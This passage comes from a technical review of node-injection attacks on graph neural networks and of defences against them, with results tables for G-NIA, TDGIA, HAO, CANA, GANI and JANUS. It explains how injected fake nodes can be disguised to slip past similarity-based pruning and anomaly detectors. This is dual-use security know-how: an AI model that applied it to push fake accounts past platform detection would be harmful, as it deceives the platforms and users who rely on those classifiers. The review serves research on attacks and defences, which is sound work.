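G-NIA did about as well as direct optimisation on all three datasets. It beat AFGSM by a wide margin on Reddit, partly because Reddit's features are continuous and AFGSM can only produce binary ones. On Citeseer, where the features are binary, the two methods performed nearly equally.

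Sampling also made the Reddit targets much easier to flip because it removed most of their links. A post has about a hundred links in the full graph, but an average of fewer than four in the small random sample. The 99.9% figure therefore doesn't show that one fake post could flip almost any post in the full graph.

The features seem to be the most important part of the attack. When Tao and colleagues gave the injected node the features of a real node from the most likely wrong class, a GCN misclassified only 13.5% of the Reddit posts. The injected node has to be more extreme than a typical member of that class, at least in the right features. On Citeseer, the number of words also matters. Direct optimisation raised the error rate from 87.0% to 95.0% when it could use as many words as the longest real entry instead of the average number.

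Removing the learned features from G-NIA reduced its success most. Choosing the link at random roughly halved its success, probably in part because some links reached a neighbour instead of the target itself. When the second part of the network didn't receive the new node's features, the error rate on Reddit was 62%, which suggests that the best link depends on the features.

Tao and colleagues also adapted NIPA to this setting. Once they had turned its noisy features into zeros and ones, it did no better than a random node on Citeseer. They concluded that its earlier success came from feature values that no real paper could have.

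### Transfer depends on the kind of features

Tao and colleagues tested G-NIA without access to the target model by training it on a surrogate GCN and using the nodes it generated to attack GAT and APPNP. The table compares these results with those from training G-NIA on the target model.

| Target model | Dataset | No attack | Trained on the target | Trained on a GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | Reddit | 8.5% | 99.9% | 94.6% |
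| GAT | ogbn-products | 24.3% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| GAT | Citeseer | 21.1% | 73.7% | 36.5% |
| APPNP | Reddit | 6.7% | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| APPNP | ogbn-products | 18.6% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| APPNP | Citeseer | 19.9% | 41.5% | 28.9% |

With continuous features, attacks built on a GCN lost little of their effect when transferred to other models. In three cases, they worked better than attacks built on the target model itself, which fits Zou and colleagues' finding that a GCN makes the best surrogate. With binary features, the transferred attacks lost most of their effect. AFGSM did slightly better than G-NIA there, with error rates of 38.6% for GAT and 30.1% for APPNP.

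A likely explanation is that continuous features let the attacker push a target far enough past the surrogate's class boundary that it also crosses another model's slightly different boundary. A short list of words may only just move the target past the surrogate's boundary. If so, results on Reddit are a poor guide to attacks on systems whose features the attacker can't set freely.

Tao and colleagues left open whether G-NIA would work against models trained to resist attacks. They judged from feature plots that the injected nodes blended in with real ones, but later detectors easily identified such nodes.

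### Overall accuracy or a single target

G-NIA's 99.9% and TDGIA's drop of 12.81 points measure different things, even though both attackers have about one link per target. In a GCN, an injected node with one link has about seven times as much weight on its target as a node with 100 links has on each of its targets. G-NIA can also tailor its node's features to a single target, whereas the features of each TDGIA node have to work against up to 100 targets at once.

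TDGIA has the advantage of needing far fewer injected nodes than an attack that gives each target its own. In ogbn-arxiv, which has 48,603 test papers, an attacker would have to post 500 fake papers instead of one for each test paper.

One injected node can sometimes cause a small group of targets to be misclassified. Tao and colleagues also tested G-NIA on sets of three targets within two links of one another, allowing the injected node more links. The error rate was 92.6% on Reddit, 95.4% on ogbn-products and 63.5% on Citeseer. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) adapted G-NIA to inject several nodes. Generating them one after another ran out of memory, so the adapted version generates them all together, adding random noise to the network's input.

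The single-target results are more relevant to an attacker with a practical goal, such as getting a particular bot classified as human. TDGIA mostly flips nodes with few links, which may not include any the attacker cares about. Its results are more useful to someone who runs a model and wants to know how much its accuracy depends on neighbours that anyone could add.

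## Preserving similarity between neighbours, 2022

TDGIA and G-NIA optimise an injected node's features for damage, subject only to limits on those features. The node can therefore be very unlike its neighbours, which gives a defender a simple reason to cut its links. Chen and colleagues examined this weakness in 2022. They proved two theorems comparing injection with edge editing, proposed an attack objective that keeps injected nodes similar to their neighbours, and proved a third theorem about attacks that use it.

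### Node-centred homophily

Researchers often measure homophily by how many links join nodes with the same label. An attacker doesn't know all the labels, so Chen and colleagues use features instead. Their node-centred homophily of a node $u$ is

$$h_u = \cos(X_u, r_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j\, d_u}},$$

where $N(u)$ is the set of $u$'s neighbours and $d$ is a node's number of links, without a self-link. The vector $r_u$ is roughly what a GCN layer would collect from the neighbours. The cosine similarity of two vectors, $x \cdot y / (\lVert x\rVert \lVert y\rVert)$, is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores their length.

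In the two-coordinate example, the target (1, 0.2) has two neighbours at (1, 0.4). If these neighbours have no other links, all the weights are equal and the target's homophily is 0.98. Linking the injected node (−2, 2) to the target lowers the target's homophily to 0.20.

Feature similarity and label agreement can differ a lot. In Reddit, most links join posts with the same label, but the average node-centred homophily is only 0.31, compared with 0.59 in the benchmark's version of Cora and 0.86 in ogbn-arxiv. A similarity threshold that suits one graph may therefore be wrong for another.

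The measure also has an edge-centred version, the cosine similarity of the two nodes a link joins. Defenders usually need this version because they have to judge each link separately.

### GNNGuard and other homophily defenders

The best-known homophily defender comes from Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*. They designed it against poisoning attacks that edit links, and it can be added to most existing GNNs. In each layer, it does the following:

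1. Calculate the cosine similarity between the current representations of every two linked nodes.
2. Turn a node's similarities to its neighbours into weights, so that similar neighbours count for more.
3. Set a link's weight to zero if a learned score for that link falls below a threshold.
4. Mix the result with the weights from the previous layer, so that the graph doesn't change too abruptly from one layer to the next.

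Zhang and Zitnik illustrate this with a paper on internet technology in ogbn-arxiv. A GNN gave the correct subject a probability of 0.54. An attacker then added four links between the paper and dissimilar papers on artificial intelligence. When retrained on the altered graph, the GNN assigned the paper to artificial intelligence. With GNNGuard, the model trained on the same graph gave the correct subject a probability of 0.49.

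On 40 targets in Cora, GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy under an edge-editing attack from 25.0% to 70.5%. On ogbn-arxiv, removing the pruning step lowered accuracy from 42.5% to 35.0%, while removing the memory of earlier layers lowered it only to 40.5%.

GNNGuard's published code compares every pair of nodes, which is too slow for large graphs. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote two faster homophily defenders. EGuard calculates similarities only for existing links. RGAT drops links below a fixed threshold, gives the remaining neighbours equal weight, and adds layer normalisation. On Cora, the three defenders averaged between 64% and 67% accuracy over all the injection attacks in the study, while a plain GCN averaged 37%. Without an attack, the accuracy of all three was within 1.5 percentage points of the GCN's.

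### Replacing an added edge with a new node

The first theorem concerns a model without any such defence. Against this model, an attacker who injects up to $\Delta$ nodes can do at least as much damage as one who makes up to $\Delta$ edge edits. The result assumes that the model is a fixed linearised GNN, $\Delta$ is far smaller than the number of nodes in the graph, every original node has at least one link, and both attackers play optimally.

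The proof converts each edit into an injected node. Suppose the edge-editing attacker links the target $u$ to an existing node $v$. The injection attacker instead adds a node $w$, links it to both $u$ and $v$, and chooses its features so that the prediction for $u$ comes out the same. In a one-layer model, with $\tilde d$ for the original degrees including self-links, this requires

$$\frac{X_w}{\sqrt{3(\tilde d_u+1)}} = \frac{X_v}{\sqrt{(\tilde d_v+1)(\tilde d_u+1)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad X_w = \sqrt{\frac{3}{\tilde d_v+1}}\; X_v.$$

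The 3 is the degree of $w$, which has two links and a self-link. Since $v$ already had at least one link, the factor in front of $X_v$ is at most 1. The injected node's features are therefore those of $v$, possibly scaled down, and they stay within the permitted range if that range includes zero. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to more layers by induction. For deleted links and altered features, they use a new node linked to $u$ alone.

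Having matched the edit, the injection attacker can go on improving $X_w$. The edge-editing attacker is stuck with whatever features $v$ has.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose another node in the graph has features (0.2, 1). Linking the target to it adds −0.8 to the target's sum of 2.0, which isn't enough to change the class. An injected copy of that node would also add −0.8, but the attacker could then change the copy's features to (−2, 2), which adds −4 instead and flips the target's class.

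The theorem depends heavily on how it compares the two budgets. It counts one injected node as equal to one edge edit, although the node comes with two links and a full set of features to choose. Whether this is fair depends on how hard each action is for the attacker. The comparison favours edge editing if an attacker can open an account for ten cents but would have to break into another to change its links, and it favours injection if every link needs someone's consent. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use less of the budget by merging injected nodes with similar features.

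The mapping also matches the prediction only at $u$. An added link changes what $v$ receives too, and matching that effect would require $w$ to resemble $u$ instead. An attacker who wants both effects may need to inject two nodes for one edge. The extension from linearised models to ordinary GCNs holds only on average, assuming that every path through the network is equally likely to be active.

### Why optimising the features lowers similarity

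The second theorem shows how the advantage can disappear. An attacker optimising $X_w$ pushes it away from features that favour the target's class. If the target's own features favour that class, as they usually do in a homophilous graph, the injected node becomes less and less like the target.

The table shows how projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the copied node from the example. PGD adjusts the features in small steps and keeps them within the permitted range, here −2 to 2. Each step lowers the first coordinate and raises the second by the same amount until the second reaches its limit.

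| Injected node | Added to the target's sum | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 1) | −0.8 | 0.38 |
| (−0.3, 1.5) | −1.8 | 0.00 |
| (−0.8, 2) | −2.8 | −0.18 |
| (−2, 2) | −4.0 | −0.55 |

A defender who prunes links with a similarity of zero or less would keep the link to the original node at (0.2, 1) but cut the link to the optimised node at (−2, 2), so the more harmful attack would have no effect.

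The formal version adds several assumptions to those of the first theorem. The edge-editing attacker only adds links, and the injection attacker starts from the mapping above and optimises the features with PGD, using a linearised surrogate trained on at least one node from each class. With $C$ classes, every node's feature vector has a 1 in the position of its own class and $-1/(C-1)$ everywhere else. The defender prunes every link between nodes that are no more similar than the least similar linked pair in the original graph. Under these conditions, injection does no more damage than the edge-editing attack it is derived from.

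With these idealised features, the theorem mostly compares two attacks that have both failed, which makes it much weaker than it sounds. The features reveal each node's class, so a model could classify every node correctly without using the links. They also allow only two values of similarity, 1 within a class and $-1/(C-1)$ between classes. If the original graph has any links between classes, the pruning rule removes all such links, including those the edge-editing attacker adds. If it has none, the rule removes every link in the graph.

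The proof also leaves out the case where both attackers' links survive. Chen and colleagues call this case unlikely, because the injection attacker would have kept optimising the features and lowered the similarity further.

The experiments are better evidence, because real features vary within a class and some links between classes join fairly similar nodes. Chen and colleagues found that injection damaged undefended models more than edge editing did, but that homophily defenders stopped injection almost completely, while edge editing still changed some of their predictions.

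The loss of similarity comes from optimising the features, not from adding nodes as such. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested an injection attack on models that classify whole graphs. The attacker could inject only real users from other graphs, with their features unchanged. Homophily did not fall significantly, and for most models it rose as the attack budget grew. Removing nodes with lower homophily than any in the training data would not have stopped this attack.

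### The Harmonious Adversarial Objective

To get past homophily defenders, Chen and colleagues add a reward for similarity to the attacker's loss. They call the result the Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO):

$$\min_{G'}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\bigl(f_\theta(G')\bigr) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{w} h_w.$$

The first term is the usual attack loss, which falls as the model makes more mistakes. The second is the average homophily of the $m$ injected nodes, weighted by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, the objective is that of the original attack, so HAO can be added to PGD, TDGIA or any other attack that optimises features by gradient.

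The term takes only a few lines of code in the published implementation, *GIA-HAO*, by the GitHub user LFhase. The program averages the features of each injected node's neighbours, calculates the cosine similarity between this average and the node's own features, and adds the mean similarity to the loss that the attacker tries to raise.

The next table shows how much harder preserving similarity makes the attack in the example, where the attacker must lower the target's sum from 2.0 to zero or below.

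| Injected node | Similarity to the target | Added to the sum | Nodes needed to flip the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 2) | −0.55 | −4.0 | 1, if the defender doesn't prune |
| (0, 2) | 0.20 | −2.0 | 1 |
| (0.2, 2) | 0.29 | −1.8 | 2 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0.75 | −0.5 | 4 |

At a threshold of zero, the defender prunes only the first of these. The attacker could therefore use a single node at (0, 2), but might prefer two at (0.2, 2), which is slightly safer if the threshold is unknown. A defender with a threshold of 0.9 would prune all four kinds of node and still keep the target's real neighbours, whose similarity to it is 0.98. Such a strict threshold is rarely practical on real graphs, because many genuine links join less similar nodes. Chen and colleagues used thresholds between 0.1 and 0.2 on their main datasets.

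Cosine similarity also ignores length, which leaves a loophole. A node at (1, 10) has the same similarity as one at (0.2, 2), 0.29, because both point in the same direction, but it adds −9 to the sum. Pruning by cosine similarity therefore needs limits on the features, or layer normalisation, to contain the damage.

By the third theorem, which uses the same assumptions as the second, an attack with HAO does at least as much damage against the pruning defender as the same attack without it. In the proof, the gradients for damage and similarity point in opposite directions, and the features stop changing once the two balance.

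This doesn't guarantee that HAO's links survive. Raising a node's similarity from −0.55 to −0.1 makes no difference if the threshold is zero. Making $\lambda$ very large doesn't help either, because the injected node then becomes too similar to its neighbours to mislead the model. Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 8 and kept those that did not weaken the attack on the surrogate.

HAO optimises an injected node's similarity to its neighbours' combined features, but the defender compares the node with each neighbour individually. A node with twenty links may score highly and still be unlike some of its neighbours, and the defender can prune those links. An attacker using HAO should therefore choose each node's targets carefully.

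### Choosing links that suit the objective

Many attacks fix the links first and assume that the features will then do as much damage as possible. HAO stops short of that, so links that were good choices for the original attack may no longer be. Chen and colleagues propose several alternatives:

- **MetaGIA** follows the gradient of the loss with respect to each possible link, taking into account how that link would change the optimised features. This is expensive, so in practice it adds links in batches.
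- **AGIA** treats the links as numbers between 0 and 1, and alternates between optimising these and optimising the features. It then keeps the links with the highest values for each injected node, up to the limit.
- **ATDGIA** adapts TDGIA's formula for finding vulnerable targets, so it needs no gradients for the links.
- **SeqGIA** makes the gradient methods practical on large graphs. It ranks the targets with ATDGIA's formula, optimises links between a small group of injected nodes and the most vulnerable targets, adds those nodes to the graph, and repeats.

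ATDGIA's score for a target $v$ is

$$s_v = (1-p_v)\;\mathbb{1}[v \text{ keeps its original predicted class}]\left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{d_v\, d}} + \frac{0.1}{d_v}\right),$$

where $p_v$ is the surrogate's probability for that class, $d$ is the limit on links per injected node, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Unlike TDGIA, ATDGIA prefers targets close to the boundary and drops any that have already flipped, because further links would lower homophily without causing another error.

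For the gradient methods, the homophily term helped only when optimising the features. Including it when optimising the links made the attacks worse, so Chen and colleagues set its weight there to zero. They suspect the cause is noise from treating yes-or-no links as continuous numbers.

### Results against 38 defences

The experiments covered 38 models and six datasets: Cora, Citeseer, ogbn-arxiv, Reddit, the competition's AMiner graph, and Computers, a network of products bought together. The attacker struck after training, using a three-layer GCN to build the attacks without access to the target models. On Cora, the attacker could inject 60 nodes with up to 20 links each. This was a large attack, since the maximum of 1,200 new links equals 23% of the links already in the graph.

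Many of the 38 models combine several techniques, such as pruning, layer normalisation and adversarial training. The table compares the best homophily defender with the best of these combined defences. Each figure is the highest accuracy of any model in its group, so the best model can differ between columns.

| Dataset | Best homophily defender, TDGIA | With HAO | Best combined defence, TDGIA | With HAO | MLP |
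|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.44% | 56.95% | 85.72% | 79.45% | 61.75% |
| Citeseer | 74.76% | 60.91% | 75.26% | 72.51% | 65.55% |
| Computers | 88.32% | 74.77% | 91.40% | 90.42% | 84.14% |

Without HAO, TDGIA did little damage to the best homophily defenders on Cora, where the highest accuracy on the clean graph was 85.74%. Adding HAO made the best homophily defender less accurate than an MLP on all three datasets. ATDGIA with HAO did even more damage on Cora, reducing the best homophily defender's accuracy to 42.18%.

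HAO gained much less against the combined defences. On Cora, it lowered the highest accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 26.5 for the homophily defenders, and on Computers by only one point. The results for individual models on Cora help to explain why:

| Model | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA with HAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 83.61% | 83.44% | 50.79% |
| RGAT | 85.74% | 81.79% | 56.95% |
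| GCN with layer normalisation and adversarial training | 86.37% | 79.31% | 79.45% |
| EGuard with layer normalisation and adversarial training | 83.48% | 83.13% | 77.93% |

The third model doesn't prune links, so disguising the injected nodes doesn't help the attacker. The fourth prunes most of the obvious injected nodes and has two further protections against those it misses. Its accuracy on Cora averaged 79.3% over the clean graph and ten attacks, the highest of all 38 models. HAO therefore seems to defeat similarity-based pruning, but not robust models in general.

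However, the combined defences can also fail when the attacker concentrates on fewer targets. In a second set of experiments, the attacker had 800 targets: the 200 that the surrogate classified most confidently, the 200 that it classified least confidently, and 400 random ones. On ogbn-arxiv, the budget allowed 15 injected links per target. The best combined defence had an accuracy of 72.1% on these targets without an attack. Under the most damaging attack with HAO, the best combined defence reached 39.5%, compared with 52.5% for the MLP. On the densely linked Reddit graph, no attack with HAO reduced the best combined defence's accuracy below 84.9%.

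### The cost against undefended models

Requiring an injected node to resemble its neighbours reduces the harm it can do to a model that would not have filtered out a dissimilar node. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and report that it grew with $\lambda$. Adding HAO to TDGIA lowered average accuracy on Cora across all 38 models only from 66.9% to 65.2%.

Liu and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off in 2025. They tested three undefended models (GCN, GAT and APPNP) and three homophily defenders (GNNGuard, EGuard and RGAT). The table shows average accuracy under TDGIA with 5% injected nodes. Like the earlier figures, these probably count only nodes that the models classified correctly before the attack.

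| Dataset | Undefended, TDGIA | Undefended, with HAO | Homophily defenders, TDGIA | Homophily defenders, with HAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 89.9% | 92.9% | 98.4% | 90.9% |
| Citeseer | 94.7% | 98.5% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| Pubmed | 95.0% | 96.5% | 99.6% | 95.1% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 90.0% | 93.4% | 98.9% | 90.9% |

Adding HAO to TDGIA reduced its damage to undefended models by about a third on ogbn-arxiv and by over two thirds on Citeseer. On Citeseer, it also made the attack only slightly more effective against the homophily defenders. Liu and colleagues found that HAO was less effective at preserving homophily when features are discrete, as they are in this version of Citeseer, probably because it relies on the surrogate's gradients.

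How much HAO weakens an attack against undefended models also depends on the attack. For AGIA on ogbn-arxiv, HAO raised the undefended models' accuracy by less than one point and lowered the homophily defenders' accuracy from 99.0% to 85.6%. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target model prunes links would probably accept that trade-off, but might not accept the one for TDGIA on Citeseer.

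### Similar does not mean unnoticeable

Chen and colleagues call an attack homophily-unnoticeable if it shifts the distribution of $h_u$ over the whole graph by no more than a set amount. HAO only rewards similarity and doesn't enforce this limit directly. They treat getting past a homophily defender as an approximate test of whether the limit holds.

Comparing whole distributions is a weak check. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined four such tests, including one based on node-centred homophily. Their attacker produced four times as many harmful links as needed and chose those that changed the test's score the least. This reduced the scores by 64% to 100% and weakened the attack by at most two percentage points. None of the tests reached statistical significance until the added links exceeded 10% of the original number.

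Jo and colleagues studied links added between existing nodes in Cora, so their figures may not carry over to injection. The underlying problem should still apply, because a few hundred strange nodes barely change a distribution over a hundred thousand. This is a reason for caution about *Devil's Hand* (2025), which compares homophily distributions before and after a poisoning attack on privacy-preserving graph learning and concludes that the attack is highly resistant to homophily-based defences. Defenders can also check more than similarity to neighbours, and later anomaly detectors still caught many of HAO's nodes.

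### Graphs without homophily

All of this assumes that linked nodes normally resemble each other. In some graphs they don't, and a defender who removed links between dissimilar nodes would mostly remove genuine ones.

Chen and colleagues tested HAO on Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs in which only about a quarter of links join nodes with the same label. Adding HAO to TDGIA still lowered the accuracy of the best homophily defender, from 61.95% to 46.36% on Chameleon and from 35.66% to 31.51% on Squirrel. The result surprised Chen and colleagues, who suggest that GNNs may implicitly learn some other form of similarity. A simpler explanation is that neighbours' features are similar even though their labels often differ. Average node-centred homophily is 0.62 in Chameleon and 0.58 in Squirrel, about the same as in Cora. These graphs therefore don't show what would happen if neighbours had dissimilar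 features.

HAO did not help every attack. On Chameleon, average accuracy across all the defences under PGD was 33.2% without HAO and 38.0% with it, so HAO made the attack weaker overall.

When a graph's features are missing or unrelated to its links, attackers and defenders need a criterion other than feature similarity. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing the features with embeddings computed from the graph's structure. Zhang and Zitnik had already tried a structural criterion in 2020. They built artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes without features, in which each node's label was its structural role, such as its position in a small house-shaped group. They described each node by 73 numbers that count the small patterns of links around it, and had GNNGuard compare those numbers instead of features. Under an edge-editing attack, one GNN's accuracy was 45.0% without the defence and 77.5% with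 it, compared with 89.1% without an attack.

That experiment did not include injected nodes. An attacker who injects nodes chooses their links, including any links between them, and so would have considerable control over the patterns that this version of GNNGuard compares.

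## Detecting injected nodes and making them look normal, 2022 to 2025

A homophily defender compares an injected node with its neighbours, but a defender can also compare it with every other node in the graph and delete it if it looks unusual. In *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* (2022), Tao, Cao and colleagues tested this defence on G-NIA, the single-node attack that some of them had developed a year earlier. On ogbn-products, standard anomaly detectors found about 98% of G-NIA's nodes, and 91% when the attack used HAO. Deleting the flagged nodes cut G-NIA's success rate from about 99% to roughly 20%, about the share of nodes a GCN misclassifies without any attack.

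G-NIA had kept its features between −20 and 20, well inside the real range of about −75 to 153. But a node can have a plausible value for every feature and still be unlike any real node. In ogbn-products, the average distance from a real node to the most similar other real node is 0.73. For G-NIA's injected nodes, the average was 23.4.

### How the detectors flag a node

Tao and colleagues used five detectors. Each takes as input a list of numbers that summarises a node and its neighbourhood, so a node can be flagged for unusual links as well as unusual features.

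- **COPOD**, a probabilistic method, works out how extreme each number is compared with the rest of the graph and combines the results.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the directions in which the nodes vary most, and flags nodes that don't fit this pattern.
- **HBOS** draws a histogram of each number and flags nodes whose values fall in nearly empty bars.
- **Isolation Forest** repeatedly splits the nodes at random thresholds. An unusual node ends up alone after only a few splits.
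- **An autoencoder** is a neural network that compresses the numbers and tries to reconstruct them. It flags the nodes it reconstructs badly.

None of these needs examples of fake nodes to learn from.

### The cost of false alarms

Tao and colleagues do not report how many real nodes the detectors flagged, but their results on clean graphs suggest that deleting real nodes reduces accuracy. With COPOD in place, the model misclassified 25.2% of the targets in ogbn-products without an attack, but only 21.3% under a G-NIA attack. This is probably because the detector deletes a fixed share of nodes. Under attack, most of the deleted nodes are fake, but on a clean graph they are all real, so the model loses useful neighbours.

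The share of deletions that are correct also depends on how common fake nodes are. Tao and colleagues injected 2,099 nodes into a graph of 10,494. A detector that finds 98% of the fake nodes and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones would delete 2,057 fake nodes and 525 real ones, so about four in five deletions would be correct. If the attacker injected only 21 nodes, the detector would still delete 525 real ones, and fewer than one in twenty deletions would be correct. A social network could limit the harm by hiding flagged accounts from the GNN instead of closing them.

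### CANA: matching whole neighbourhoods

Tao and colleagues then designed CANA, an addition to existing attacks that makes injected nodes harder to detect. It counts injected nodes as camouflaged if their ego networks (each node, its direct neighbours and the links among them) have the same distribution as those of real nodes. Each injected node must therefore look like a real one, and the injected nodes must vary as real nodes do. HAO, by contrast, only rewards a node for resembling its own neighbours.

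CANA trains a discriminator to tell the ego networks of injected nodes from those of real nodes. Greedy-GAN's discriminator had read only features, whereas CANA's is a GNN and also reads links. The attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[\log D(G_w)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{u,w}\bigl[\,d(u,w)\,\bigr].$$

The first term is the usual attack loss. In the second, $D(G_w)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the ego network of injected node $w$ is real. In the third, $d(u,w)$ is the distance between the representations of two injected nodes. Without this last term, the injected nodes might all end up with the same disguise. Training alternates between several steps for the discriminator and one for the attack.

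On ogbn-products, a weight of $\alpha = 0.5$ worked best. At $\alpha = 5$, the injected nodes were so similar to real ones that they did less damage. Tao and colleagues also removed each added term in turn. The average error rate across all detectors and defences was 50.9% for the full method, 48.9% without the discriminator and 33.7% without the diversity term. By these figures, the diversity term matters more, but Tao and colleagues conclude that the discriminator does, so they may have swapped the last two numbers.

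### Measuring the disguise with GraphFD

To measure camouflage, Tao and colleagues convert each ego network into a vector and treat the vectors of real and injected nodes as two normal distributions. The Graph Fréchet Distance (GraphFD) between them is

$$\text{GraphFD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_m \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_m - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_m)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance for real nodes, and $\mu_m$ and $\Sigma_m$ are those for injected nodes. A lower value means a better disguise.

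If each vector had only one entry, the formula would simplify to $(\mu_r-\mu_m)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_m)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real nodes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Injected nodes with a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation score 9. If the injected nodes all have the value 0, they score 1 because they lack the variation of real nodes.

On ogbn-products, G-NIA scored about 26,750 by itself, 5,070 with HAO and 100 with CANA. TDGIA scored 791 by itself and 62 with CANA, but HAO made its injected nodes look less normal, raising the score to 7,391. CANA helped much less on ogbn-arxiv, where it lowered PGD's score only from 2,179 to 2,031.

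### Attacks with the detectors in place

The table shows the share of targets misclassified after the defender deletes the flagged nodes, averaged over the five detectors.

| Dataset | Attack | No attack | Attack alone | With HAO | With CANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products | G-NIA | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.3% | 56.4% |
| ogbn-products | TDGIA | 25.3% | 43.2% | 27.7% | 47.8% |
| ogbn-products | PGD | 25.3% | 37.1% | 32.2% | 43.0% |
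| Reddit | G-NIA | 9.2% | 8.2% | 8.3% | 48.2% |
| Reddit | TDGIA | 9.2% | 17.4% | 8.7% | 30.4% |
| Reddit | PGD | 9.2% | 12.2% | 12.9% | 43.7% |
| ogbn-arxiv | G-NIA | 30.2% | 29.2% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| ogbn-arxiv | TDGIA | 30.2% | 29.1% | 29.2% | 37.9% |
| ogbn-arxiv | PGD | 30.2% | 30.6% | 52.5% | 54.3% |

CANA did best in every row, though HAO came close twice on ogbn-arxiv. The detectors were less reliable than they appeared against G-NIA. On ogbn-products, undisguised TDGIA still had an error rate of 43.2% after the detectors were applied.

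CANA helped less against defences that keep all the nodes, and sometimes weakened the attack. On ogbn-products, GNNGuard misclassified 39.2% of the targets under TDGIA alone and 30.6% under TDGIA with CANA. On Reddit, PGD raised GNNGuard's error rate to 52.2% with HAO but only to 34.8% with CANA. This is unsurprising, since GNNGuard checks the similarity between neighbours, which HAO targets.

An attacker often doesn't know whether the platform filters nodes. Tao and colleagues suggest first injecting 1% of the budget without a disguise, and adding CANA only if that fails. But the attacker would need to see the model's predictions for the targets to know whether the first attempt failed, and a failed attempt could give the defender examples of fake nodes to learn from.

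### GANI: copying the graph's statistics

Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *GANI*, took a simpler approach and built normal-looking nodes directly from the graph's statistics. GANI is a poisoning attack that tries to lower accuracy over the whole graph. It creates each injected node as follows:

1. Pick a random real node and copy its number of links, up to twice the average.
2. Pick a random class and switch on the words that are most common in it, using as many as the average node has. For continuous features, use the class's average non-zero value.
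3. Choose neighbours from other classes with a genetic algorithm. This starts with 40 random sets of neighbours, mixes and alters them for up to 100 rounds, and keeps the sets that make a surrogate misclassify the most nodes.

Many sets of neighbours cause the same number of errors. GANI breaks ties by choosing the set that most reduces the share of links joining nodes of the same class.

GANI caused moderate damage. With 5% injected nodes, a GCN's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.3% on Cora and from 86.5% to 83.9% on Pubmed. A homophily defender made little difference, and accuracy on Cora was 78.4% with it. Most of the damage came from the choice of neighbours, since accuracy on Cora was still 83.0% when the injected nodes had GANI's features but random links.

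Fang and colleagues tested the disguise with DOMINANT, an anomaly detector that uses a GNN to compress and reconstruct a graph's links and node features. They measured AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random injected node a higher anomaly score than a random real one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and DOMINANT scored 0.32 on Cora, 0.43 on Citeseer, 0.49 on Cora-ML and 0.20 on Pubmed. When it flagged as many nodes as the attack had injected, about 124 on Cora, all the flagged nodes were real.

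An AUC far below 0.5 is still useful to a defender, who can reverse the ranking and flag the nodes that look most normal. On Pubmed, this would give an AUC of 0.80.

An even more obvious weakness of GANI, which Fang and colleagues mention, is that all injected nodes with the same assigned class have identical features. Pubmed has three classes, so the attack's roughly 986 injected nodes share three sets of features, and a simple search for duplicates would probably find them. Fang and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to the features, which would defeat a search for exact duplicates. They report DOMINANT's results only for GANI, so we don't know whether it would have caught the other attacks.

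### JANUS: local and global constraints

Injected nodes that each look normal could still form a strange pattern together. *JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this with one constraint on each node's features and another on the structure around it. It is an evasion attack that uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for increasing the target model's loss and an extra reward for each misclassification.

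The local constraint compares the injected node's features $x$ with the features $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of well-connected real nodes near the target. The penalty is

$$\min_{\gamma}\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \gamma_j \lVert x - x_j \rVert^2, \qquad \gamma_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j \gamma_j = 1.$$

Zhang and colleagues derive this penalty from optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently. With a single injected node, the penalty reduces to the squared distance between that node and the nearest real node, because the minimum puts all the weight on the nearest node.

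The global constraint in JANUS has two parts. First, a discriminator learns to tell real graph data from data the attack has altered. Second, the generator receives a random code that another network must recover from the altered graph, which encourages the generator to learn several distinct patterns instead of repeating one. But JANUS calculates the second part from the area around each target, so it doesn't directly check whether the patterns look strange across the whole graph.

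With one injected node and one link per target, JANUS raised a GCN's error rate from 19.1% to 60.7% on Cora and from 21.9% to 89.5% on Pubmed. The best of the five other attacks reached 39.1% and 73.4%.

JANUS's constraints, unlike HAO and CANA, seemed to make the attack stronger even against an undefended model. On Citeseer, JANUS reached an error rate of 66.9%, compared with 58.3% without the local constraint, 52.6% without the global one and 43.2% with neither. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stealth makes attacks more effective. Another explanation is that the constraints made the reinforcement learning work better. The version with neither did worse than G²A2C, another reinforcement learning attack, which reached 50.3% without such constraints.

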